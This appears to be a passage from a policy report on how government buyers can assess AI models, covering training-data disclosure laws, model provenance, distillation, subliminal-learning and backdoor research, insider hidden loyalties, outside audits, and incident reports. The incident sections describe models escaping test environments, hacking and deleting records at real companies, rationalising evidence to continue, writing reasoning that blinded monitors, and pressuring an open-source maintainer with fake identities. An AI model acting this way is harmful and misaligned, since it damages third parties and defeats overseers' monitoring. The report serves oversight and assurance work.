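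When the foundation released its standard in June 2025, the format did not yet include details of the training data, which Maruseac and colleagues listed as future work. Even with a perfect signature, an agency that uses a closed model through a cloud service cannot check the files itself. It never receives them, so it has to rely on the host.

### What developers have to disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers have to name large public datasets, describe the material they collected from the web, and state whether they trained on their users' data. They also have to name any publicly released general-purpose model whose outputs they trained on. A firm that modifies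 another company's model enough to become the legal provider of the modified version must name the original model, but has to describe only the data it added.

The summary is unlikely to expose poisoning. For web data, a large developer lists only the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, so a small site with a poisoned page would probably not be listed. If the poison were on a big code-hosting site, as was roughly the case with what Pliny the Liberator planted for DeepSeek, the summary would give only the site's name, which would also cover an enormous number of harmless files. The developer reports the size of its data only in three very broad ranges and need not give the exact mix. It can describe private datasets from outside suppliers in general terms if their use isn't publicly known. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and a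 summary this general would not reveal them.

This is not really a failing of the law, which aims mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. A developer that breaks it can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rule, checks whether the developer has completed the form properly, not the individual works.

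Compliance started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found five published summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. The AI Office was not due to begin enforcement until August 2026, and models on the market before the rule took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026 and requires even less detail. Developers must publish a "high-level" summary covering 12 categories of information. According to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a compliance mechanism. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI had posted a short summary touching on each category, while Anthropic had used a more structured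 format. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described both summaries as broad and well short of naming specific datasets.

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. As Sokhansanj explains in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the company argued that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. A federal court refused on March 5 to stop enforcement, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from a policy group that supports the law, expected a decision later in 2026.

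Security is a better reason than trade secrecy to limit what developers publish, because a public list of every site a developer collects from would show attackers where to plant their material. An agency worried about poisoning would do better with a detailed record that the developer shows to a government assessor in confidence. The AI Act has a similar arrangement for general-purpose models, except some open-source ones. Their developers must keep technical documentation of where the training data came from and how they filtered it, and must give it to the AI Office on request. The Act's confidentiality rules protect this documentation. California's law requires only the public summary.

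### Cursor and the Kimi weights

A buyer may have trouble learning even the name of the parent model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that firms can adapt and rename an open-weight model without disclosing its origin. In March 2026 Anysphere released the coding model Composer 2 in its Cursor software. It scored 61.3 on the company's own benchmark, up from 44.2 for the previous Composer, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). After users noticed references to Moonshot AI's Kimi models and pressed for an explanation, Anysphere confirmed that it had started from the open weights of Kimi K2.5.

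eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that Cursor had merely relabeled the base model, but it is poor evidence about backdoors, because the share of computing power does not measure how much of the original behavior remains. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly.

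Anysphere later published a paper on how it trained Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 also began with Kimi's weights. Anysphere trained it further on a large body of code, then rewarded it for completing tasks in a simulated version of the Cursor software. Anysphere did not disclose the added data. Customers use the model through Cursor, so they can't check this account by comparing its weights with Kimi's.

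An agency that wanted the full history would need records from both Cursor and Moonshot, because Cursor can describe its own training but only Moonshot knows what went into Kimi. The users who found the connection also had some luck. Cursor could have removed the references to Kimi before release, as a careful firm with something to hide would.

### Distillation and missing parents

Distillation hides a model's origin more thoroughly than renaming does. A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so an inspector who has both sets of weights can look for similarities. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, and the two models' weights may have nothing in common.

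In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. It says they bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and sent requests through gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations". Spreading the requests across many providers kept any one of them from seeing the whole campaign.

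The advisory says that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. If K2.5 kept what K2 learned, Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese model that learned partly from an American one. A complete bill of materials would list all of these models. But a developer that broke another company's terms of use to get training data would have a strong reason to omit the source, even where the EU rule requires listing it.

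Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The errors may be only in the dates, and they don't refute the wider accusation, but they suggest caution about using the advisory to trace a particular model's origin.

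NSA, CISA and FBI also advise American developers to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers so that the copied data is worth less, which could create a new problem for buyers. A Chinese developer that trains on those answers may unknowingly build errors into its model. An American firm might then build a product on that model and sell it to a US agency. The alterations are meant to reduce the value of the data, not to plant backdoors, but only the company that made them would know what to look for.

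### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A record of which models generated the training data may be necessary even when the data looks harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes names cats much more often than before.

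Students in these experiments have learned more than preferences for pets. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student was trained only on number sequences, with no names or French, yet it partly acquired this backdoor. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of those with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from teachers without that tendency.

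The effect normally requires the teacher and student to come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested two unrelated open models, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. After training on numbers from an OLMo model that favored cats, Qwen named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before.

The method of fine-tuning matters as well. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap technique that leaves the original weights, W₀, alone and trains a small correction to them:

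W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA

Here A and B are two small tables of numbers, α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank, r, limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. In one test, the original model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

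The effect also depended on the standing instructions. The student that named wolves 50% of the time had the same instructions as in training. Without them, the rate fell to 13%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behavior reliably.

Dubiński and colleagues have shown that it can carry more than the early experiments suggested, but their students also used LoRA, so they don't answer this objection. Their French result also relied on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which are more informative than its text. A version that used only text needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. The risk therefore seems greatest for an integrator that cheaply fine-tunes an open-weight model on the outputs of a closely related model. A Chinese developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers would not meet the usual conditions.

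A modified attack works without the most reassuring of those conditions. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model wrote brief answers to ordinary requests while favoring a chosen country, religion or politician. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, but models from other families, including GPT-4.1, still picked up the preference from the remaining answers. None of 11 defenses applied to the data reliably stopped the attack, even when a filtering model was told exactly how it worked or a different model rewrote every answer.

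The strength of this effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, whereas the backdoors of Souly and colleagues depended on the number. In the main experiments, all of the data came from the biased teacher. Someone who plants a few hundred web pages could not easily achieve that, but a firm that supplies a developer's whole fine-tuning set could. Audits of the finished models sometimes found signs of the attack, though less often when a password controlled the preference.

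Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model. Provenance records help because neither reading nor rewriting the data removed the problem. If the records show which company and model produced each dataset, a developer can refuse data from a source it distrusts. If a model misbehaves, the developer can also find other models trained on data from the same source.

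### Checking a record by repeating the work

All of these records depend on somebody's honesty unless an outsider can repeat the process and get the same result. For example, the National Security Agency supplied starting numbers, called "seeds", for a US standard adopted in 2000 for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic. A fixed procedure derives each curve from its seed, but the agency did not explain where the seeds came from. In principle, it could have tried a great many seeds until one produced a curve it secretly knew how to break, and some people suspected that it had.

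The seeds' origin became known only in October 2026. If the agency had published its method for generating them at the start, anyone could have repeated it and judged how much freedom it left to pick a convenient seed.

The equivalent for a language model would be to repeat its training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes a version that takes less computation. The developer saves copies of the weights throughout training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. An inspector picks some of these intervals, repeats the training and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones. The inspector has to allow some tolerance because different chips round numbers differently. Other researchers have since found ways to forge records that fall within this tolerance.

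Suppose a training run cost $100 million and the developer divided it into 1,000 equal intervals. An inspector could repeat ten of them for about $1 million. If the developer had used undisclosed data in 50 of the intervals, ten chosen at random would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of those. If it had used the data in only one interval, the chance would be 1%. The inspector would also need the training data and the saved weights, which are closely guarded secrets.

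A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it followed the stated training procedure without revealing the data or the weights, but these proofs would have to become far faster to cover a full-scale training run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving a single training step took about 15 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one step for a model with 10 billion would take more than ten days, and training a language model takes many thousands of steps.

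Even a perfect proof would show only that the recorded data produced the delivered weights. It would reveal training on unrecorded data, but it would not reveal poison in the recorded data, because an inspector who repeated the training would get the same backdoor.

At almost no cost, a developer can now compute hashes of its data, code and saved weights during training and deposit them with a third party. The hashes reveal nothing about the contents, but the developer can't later alter the record without detection. If an agency finds a backdoor two years after buying the model, investigators can demand the original files and use the hashes to confirm that they are the ones the developer had at the time.

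## How the developer works and who checks it

Confidence that nobody tampered with a training run while it was under way depends on who could change the run and who would have noticed. Deposited hashes can't rule out such tampering.

### Controls inside the company

The most direct protection against a planted backdoor is to limit who can alter the training data, the training code and the weights. In a well-run company, only a few people have that permission, a second person approves each change, and neither the person making the change nor the approver can edit the log of changes. Protecting the finished weights from theft or replacement comes too late to keep out a backdoor planted during training.

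Developers also have to guard against their own models, because they use unreleased ones for research and programming. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. A misaligned model in that position could write flawed training code or weaken the tests for its successor, so testing for misalignment only before public release is too late.

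Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before models go into internal use and two sets of controls afterwards. The first set can block an action before it happens, and includes isolated test environments, reviews of code changes and automatic filters. The second is monitoring software that searches records of what the models have already done. It can reveal a pattern of sabotage but can't undo harm such as the theft of a file.

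Employees may witness problems that leave no record, such as a colleague skipping a review or a manager asking for a bad test result to disappear. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists employee reports, automated monitoring and user feedback as ways an incident can reach OpenAI's response team. An agency could ask a vendor how many reports its staff made last year and what came of them. If a company with thousands of employees received no reports, its staff probably don't trust the reporting channel.

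Developers sometimes disclose lapses in these controls. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several from Anthropic's August report. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, Anthropic let its grading of models during training influence their written reasoning. This can teach a model to write whatever the grader likes, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Like an unflattering system card, these disclosures are more believable than a report that disclosed no lapses.

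### Insiders and hidden loyalties

An insider with access to training could give a model a hidden loyalty. Prompts rarely exposed the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted, so it is better to stop insiders from planting them than to rely on testing the model before purchase.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's standing instructions without authorization and bypassed its code review. The company promised stricter checks and published the instructions. Users noticed the change quickly because it affected so many public answers, and xAI could undo it by restoring the old text. If a loyalty were trained into the model's weights and appeared only with certain users, it would not be noticed as quickly, and the developer could not remove it by restoring old text.

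Access controls can reduce the risk of insider tampering, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 500 employees can each alter a training run alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to plant something harmful in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 4.9%. Cutting access to 50 people lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If a second person also reviews every change and catches four in five harmful ones, the chance of a successful attempt that year is about 0.1%.

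These controls assume that the company's leaders want them to work. If there is also a 0.2% chance that the leaders order the change themselves, the total risk rises to about 0.3%, and most of that risk comes from people who can overrule the reviewer. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses this danger and argues that a secretly loyal model could also pass its loyalty on to later models it helps build.

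| Who plants the loyalty | Controls that help most | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | Narrow access and a second approver | The two collude, or the approver doesn't read closely |
| An intruder using an employee's account | Strong sign-in and logs that nobody can edit | The intruder's changes look like normal work |
| The company's leaders | Outside auditors who see the data and logs, and staff who can report safely | The leaders choose what the auditors see |
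| An earlier model that works on training | Human review and monitoring of its changes | It writes more code than people can review |

One of the eight main claims about misalignment in Anthropic's report is that the danger from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. The argument for this claim takes up less than a page of the report, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* says is 186 pages long. An agency that worries more about a hidden loyalty than about misalignment that arises by accident in training should ask for much more evidence.

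### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced models and reviews what developers conclude about the models' risks. Three of its staff examined Anthropic's argument that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

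Anthropic argues first that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the skill to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that its tests would very likely have detected severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior. A model might still be misaligned only in certain situations, and for that possibility Anthropic relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards, which it thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe.

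METR's reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out. They called their work "relatively lightweight" and relied on that document alone, so they were judging an argument based on evidence that Anthropic had selected. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

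Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. An agency that read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, and it still can't see the withheld examples.

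When the evidence about a model's motives is poor, it makes sense to rely on evidence that its abilities are limited. A model has to be both inclined and able to cause a disaster, so if it clearly lacks the ability, its inclinations matter much less. Ability is also easier to test. In UK AISI's auditing game, training on a single correct example was enough to bring out the abilities that models were hiding. By contrast, a model that recognizes an alignment test can behave well for the test. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

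But the argument that a model poses little risk because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. An agency can't apply METR's conclusion about the July models to a model released in November, even if the developer has kept all of its safeguards. The conclusion also covers only catastrophic risk, and a model that poses almost none could still delete an agency's files or cut corners in its code without saying so.

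METR has reached similar verdicts before. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk of this kind, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

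Such agreement is useful to a buyer only if METR would have disagreed about a more dangerous model. In a hypothetical case where METR would agree with 95% of developers whose risk was low and 60% of those whose risk was not, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. That would raise odds of 9 to 1 that the risk is low to about 14 to 1. The criticisms in the reviews may be more useful to an agency than the verdicts, because they identify which safeguards the agency should ask about.

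### OpenAI's pauses, halt system and safety cases

OpenAI has published a lot about one control, its power to stop a model. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after a security incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures under which automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the run.

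A second pause followed from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On November 18 OpenAI set out new rules for research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model has to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), models are now trained without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors find that the model has reached the internet. For research jobs, a central system can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

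Those 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. For a problem that doesn't trigger an automatic stop, the August procedures would allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. The halt system protects OpenAI's own research, so an agency that wants to stop an agent in its network needs a separate switch that its own staff control.

The pauses show that OpenAI's containment failed at least once after the August changes, but also that the company was willing to stop expensive work, which a careless developer would be less likely to do. An inspector could check the main technical claim quite easily by ordering a halt without warning and timing it.

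OpenAI wants to gather this kind of evidence into safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough. A case for a training run might start from the claim that the model cannot affect outside systems. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the machines have no route to the internet and that a halt order works even if the model resists, each with test results attached. A reviewer can then challenge each step separately, and if the network test is a year old, every claim that depends on it is in doubt.

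OpenAI's September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admitted that AI models are hard to analyze as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants because new abilities emerge as models improve. By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its procedures. A buyer should check how much evidence each one contains, since a company can call any well-organized memo a safety case.

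A buyer can read METR's outside criticism of Anthropic's argument, but some of the evidence behind that criticism is secret. OpenAI is the only source for most of the exact procedures and times it has given.

### Who chooses the reviewer and what stays secret

A company that writes its own safety report knows the most about its model, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this problem in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after reading the system card for Claude Opus 4. nostalgebraist doubted that the model was dangerous, but kept wondering whether a company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model would have published much the same document. If so, the card provides almost no evidence about whether the model is deceptive.

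Developers can invite outsiders to review a model, but the terms of these reviews vary widely. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had 10 business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

The terms improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". The company had also signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according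 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which ones rested on redacted evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning.

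Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND program to a foundation whose main donors invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, which a bank cannot do with its regulator.

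The last objection, that METR's social ties might silence it, is the most serious. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that this hasn't happened, but nobody knows what would happen if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell. Its involvement can still be useful before it publishes anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered a fourth break-in by its models while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

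Outside groups can publish safety indexes that grade developers without their permission. The best-known index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Its panel of outside experts grades developers on public documents and their answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+. An index makes it easy to compare vendors and covers companies that would never give METR access. But it mostly measures what a company has written down, so a developer can raise its grade by publishing a policy that its engineers ignore.

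AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed something closer to a financial audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, defines four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors get limited access for a limited time, roughly what leading developers already allow. At the highest, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, so that governments could rely on it in a treaty. The levels would help procurement staff tell apart assessments that are all now called "independent", though they range from a ten-day test to months inside the company.

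| Form of check | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | There is no outside reviewer | The developer | Does not apply | Anything the law lets it omit |
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | The developer | METR, with free model access | Scores, answers and the model, briefly | The developer could edit the summary |
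| METR's October risk review | The developer | METR | The internal risk report | The developer could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | The developer | METR, with equipment from Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Some sensitive evidence |
| Safety index | The publisher | Donors | Public documents and survey answers | Anything the developer keeps private |
| Audit of the kind AVERI proposes | Depends on the rules adopted | Possibly the developer, as in finance | More at each level | Confidential evidence, though not the auditor's opinion |

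In most rows of the table, the developer picks its own auditor. A government could change that by keeping a list of approved auditors, assigning one to each developer, and paying the auditors from a common fund. It would then also have to protect them from political pressure, given the doubts about CAISI's independence.

### What European and Californian law requires

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries this risk. One way to meet these duties is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models.

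The code's safety and security chapter covers much of what a buyer would want to know. Developers that sign it write a framework for managing severe risks, including loss of control over a model, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. They must use qualified independent evaluators unless they can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or that they searched for evaluators and found no qualified ones. Their security measures against insiders include background checks on people who can access unreleased weights. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns with the authorities.

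The detailed reports go to the AI Office in confidence. A ministry that buys the model has no general right to read them, and the developer has to publish a summary only where that is needed to manage the risk. Under a separate duty, the developer must give some technical documentation to companies that build products on the model, so an agency might obtain this documentation through its contractor. Neither signing the code nor sending a report to the AI Office means that the model has been certified or approved.

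California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, and protect unreleased weights from theft or modification, including by insiders. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The law protects staff responsible for safety from retaliation, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

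SB 53 sets a high threshold for harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Tampering with a model's weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. If an insider planted a backdoor that stole a ministry's files, the developer might not have to report it under this law. Coverage also depends on the computing power used to train a model, so a developer that trains very efficiently can build a capable model that the law doesn't cover.

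Both regimes largely hold a developer to rules it writes for itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both laws and covers released models, but only some internal uses. Anthropic has a compliance framework alongside its older voluntary policy. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz complains that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility may be reasonable for the company, but a buyer should check which of the two documents a regulator can enforce.

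An agency may use these documents as evidence, as it already does with system cards, but neither law gives it a remedy if they are wrong. It can get one by writing the relevant promises into the contract. The vendor might warrant that the developer follows its published framework and agree to give notice before the developer weakens it. An agency with enough buying power could also ask to read the redacted parts in a secure room.

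### Cost, secrecy and smaller firms

Monitoring is expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing at 20% during development, which would add $20 million to a run that needed $100 million of computing. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost directly to customers. Audits add staff time and may delay a release. Sharing one audit across the whole government would make the cost per agency much lower. It would also cost less than having 50 agencies send separate questionnaires, and the government would learn more from it.

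Secrecy is a harder problem, because an evaluator who knows a developer's secrets becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) reported two attacks. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does, keep less on their own systems that could be stolen. But the developer can also watch them work, so they need a private way to discuss their findings.

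Small developers have the strongest objection to audit requirements. A company with 40 employees can't easily host six evaluators or staff a monitoring team overnight, and a rule that favored audited vendors could leave agencies with three or four suppliers. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. That is reasonable in a law about catastrophes, since the largest developers have usually built the most capable models, but it is less suitable for procurement. A small firm's model can contain a backdoor as easily as a large firm's, and the small firm probably has fewer people to notice it. For sensitive work, the government would do better to pay for a small firm's audit than to waive it.

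## Incidents and conduct in real use

Audits and tests are meant to predict how a model will behave. A government can also look at what models have already done, either in real use or in tests that went wrong. Accounts of these incidents are like a doctor's report on a patient who took a drug. Such a report can reveal a side effect that no trial looked for, but it can't show how many other people took the drug without harm.

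### Break-ins during security tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

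In all four incidents, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target in an exercise built by an outside contractor. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Nobody had told Claude which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the filters that normally block hacking.

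| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Noticed them, but kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
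| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Other developers had similar cases. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during an outside firm's test. In September, Sabin reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies (*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). According to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), the break-ins happened in May during an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, which also ran the environments in Anthropic's first three cases. Google's Heather Adkins told reporters that the incidents showed the importance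 of training powerful models "to behave responsibly", according to i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026).

Google and Anthropic used the same testing firm, so their cases are not independent evidence of how often test environments fail. They are better evidence about the models, because models from different developers attacked strangers' systems once the connection was open. A buyer therefore can't avoid the problem simply by avoiding Anthropic.

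### The diagnosis Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, so they had some reason to think the systems they found were part of the exercise. The company was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

By September, Anthropic no longer held this view. Its researchers had restarted the models at various points in the original runs, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single results without the preceding context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.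 Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this "biased reasoning". It also called the models' conduct reckless.

The reassuring example didn't hold up well either. When the researchers restarted the internal research model from the point where it had first stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5% of the time. An agency that relied on the July account would have blamed a contractor's network settings and concluded that models were becoming safer, partly because of one atypical run.

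The September account also described a training decision that no test of the finished model would have revealed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practiced on tasks that were impossible within the rules, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and Anthropic chose it because employees found it more usable. The company now considers omitting the practice a mistake. This gives a buyer useful evidence of how the developer weighed safety against convenience when the safety evidence was unclear.

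Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. An AI agent's explanations could similarly mislead an agency that reads them to supervise it. The filters on Fable 5, the public version of the model, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

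### UK AISI's incident and its replays

In the British case, by contrast, the testers had opened the internet connection on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with the developers' filters switched off. In ten runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

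In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert human. Nobody was watching the test itself, and UK AISI staff discovered the activity because general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic.

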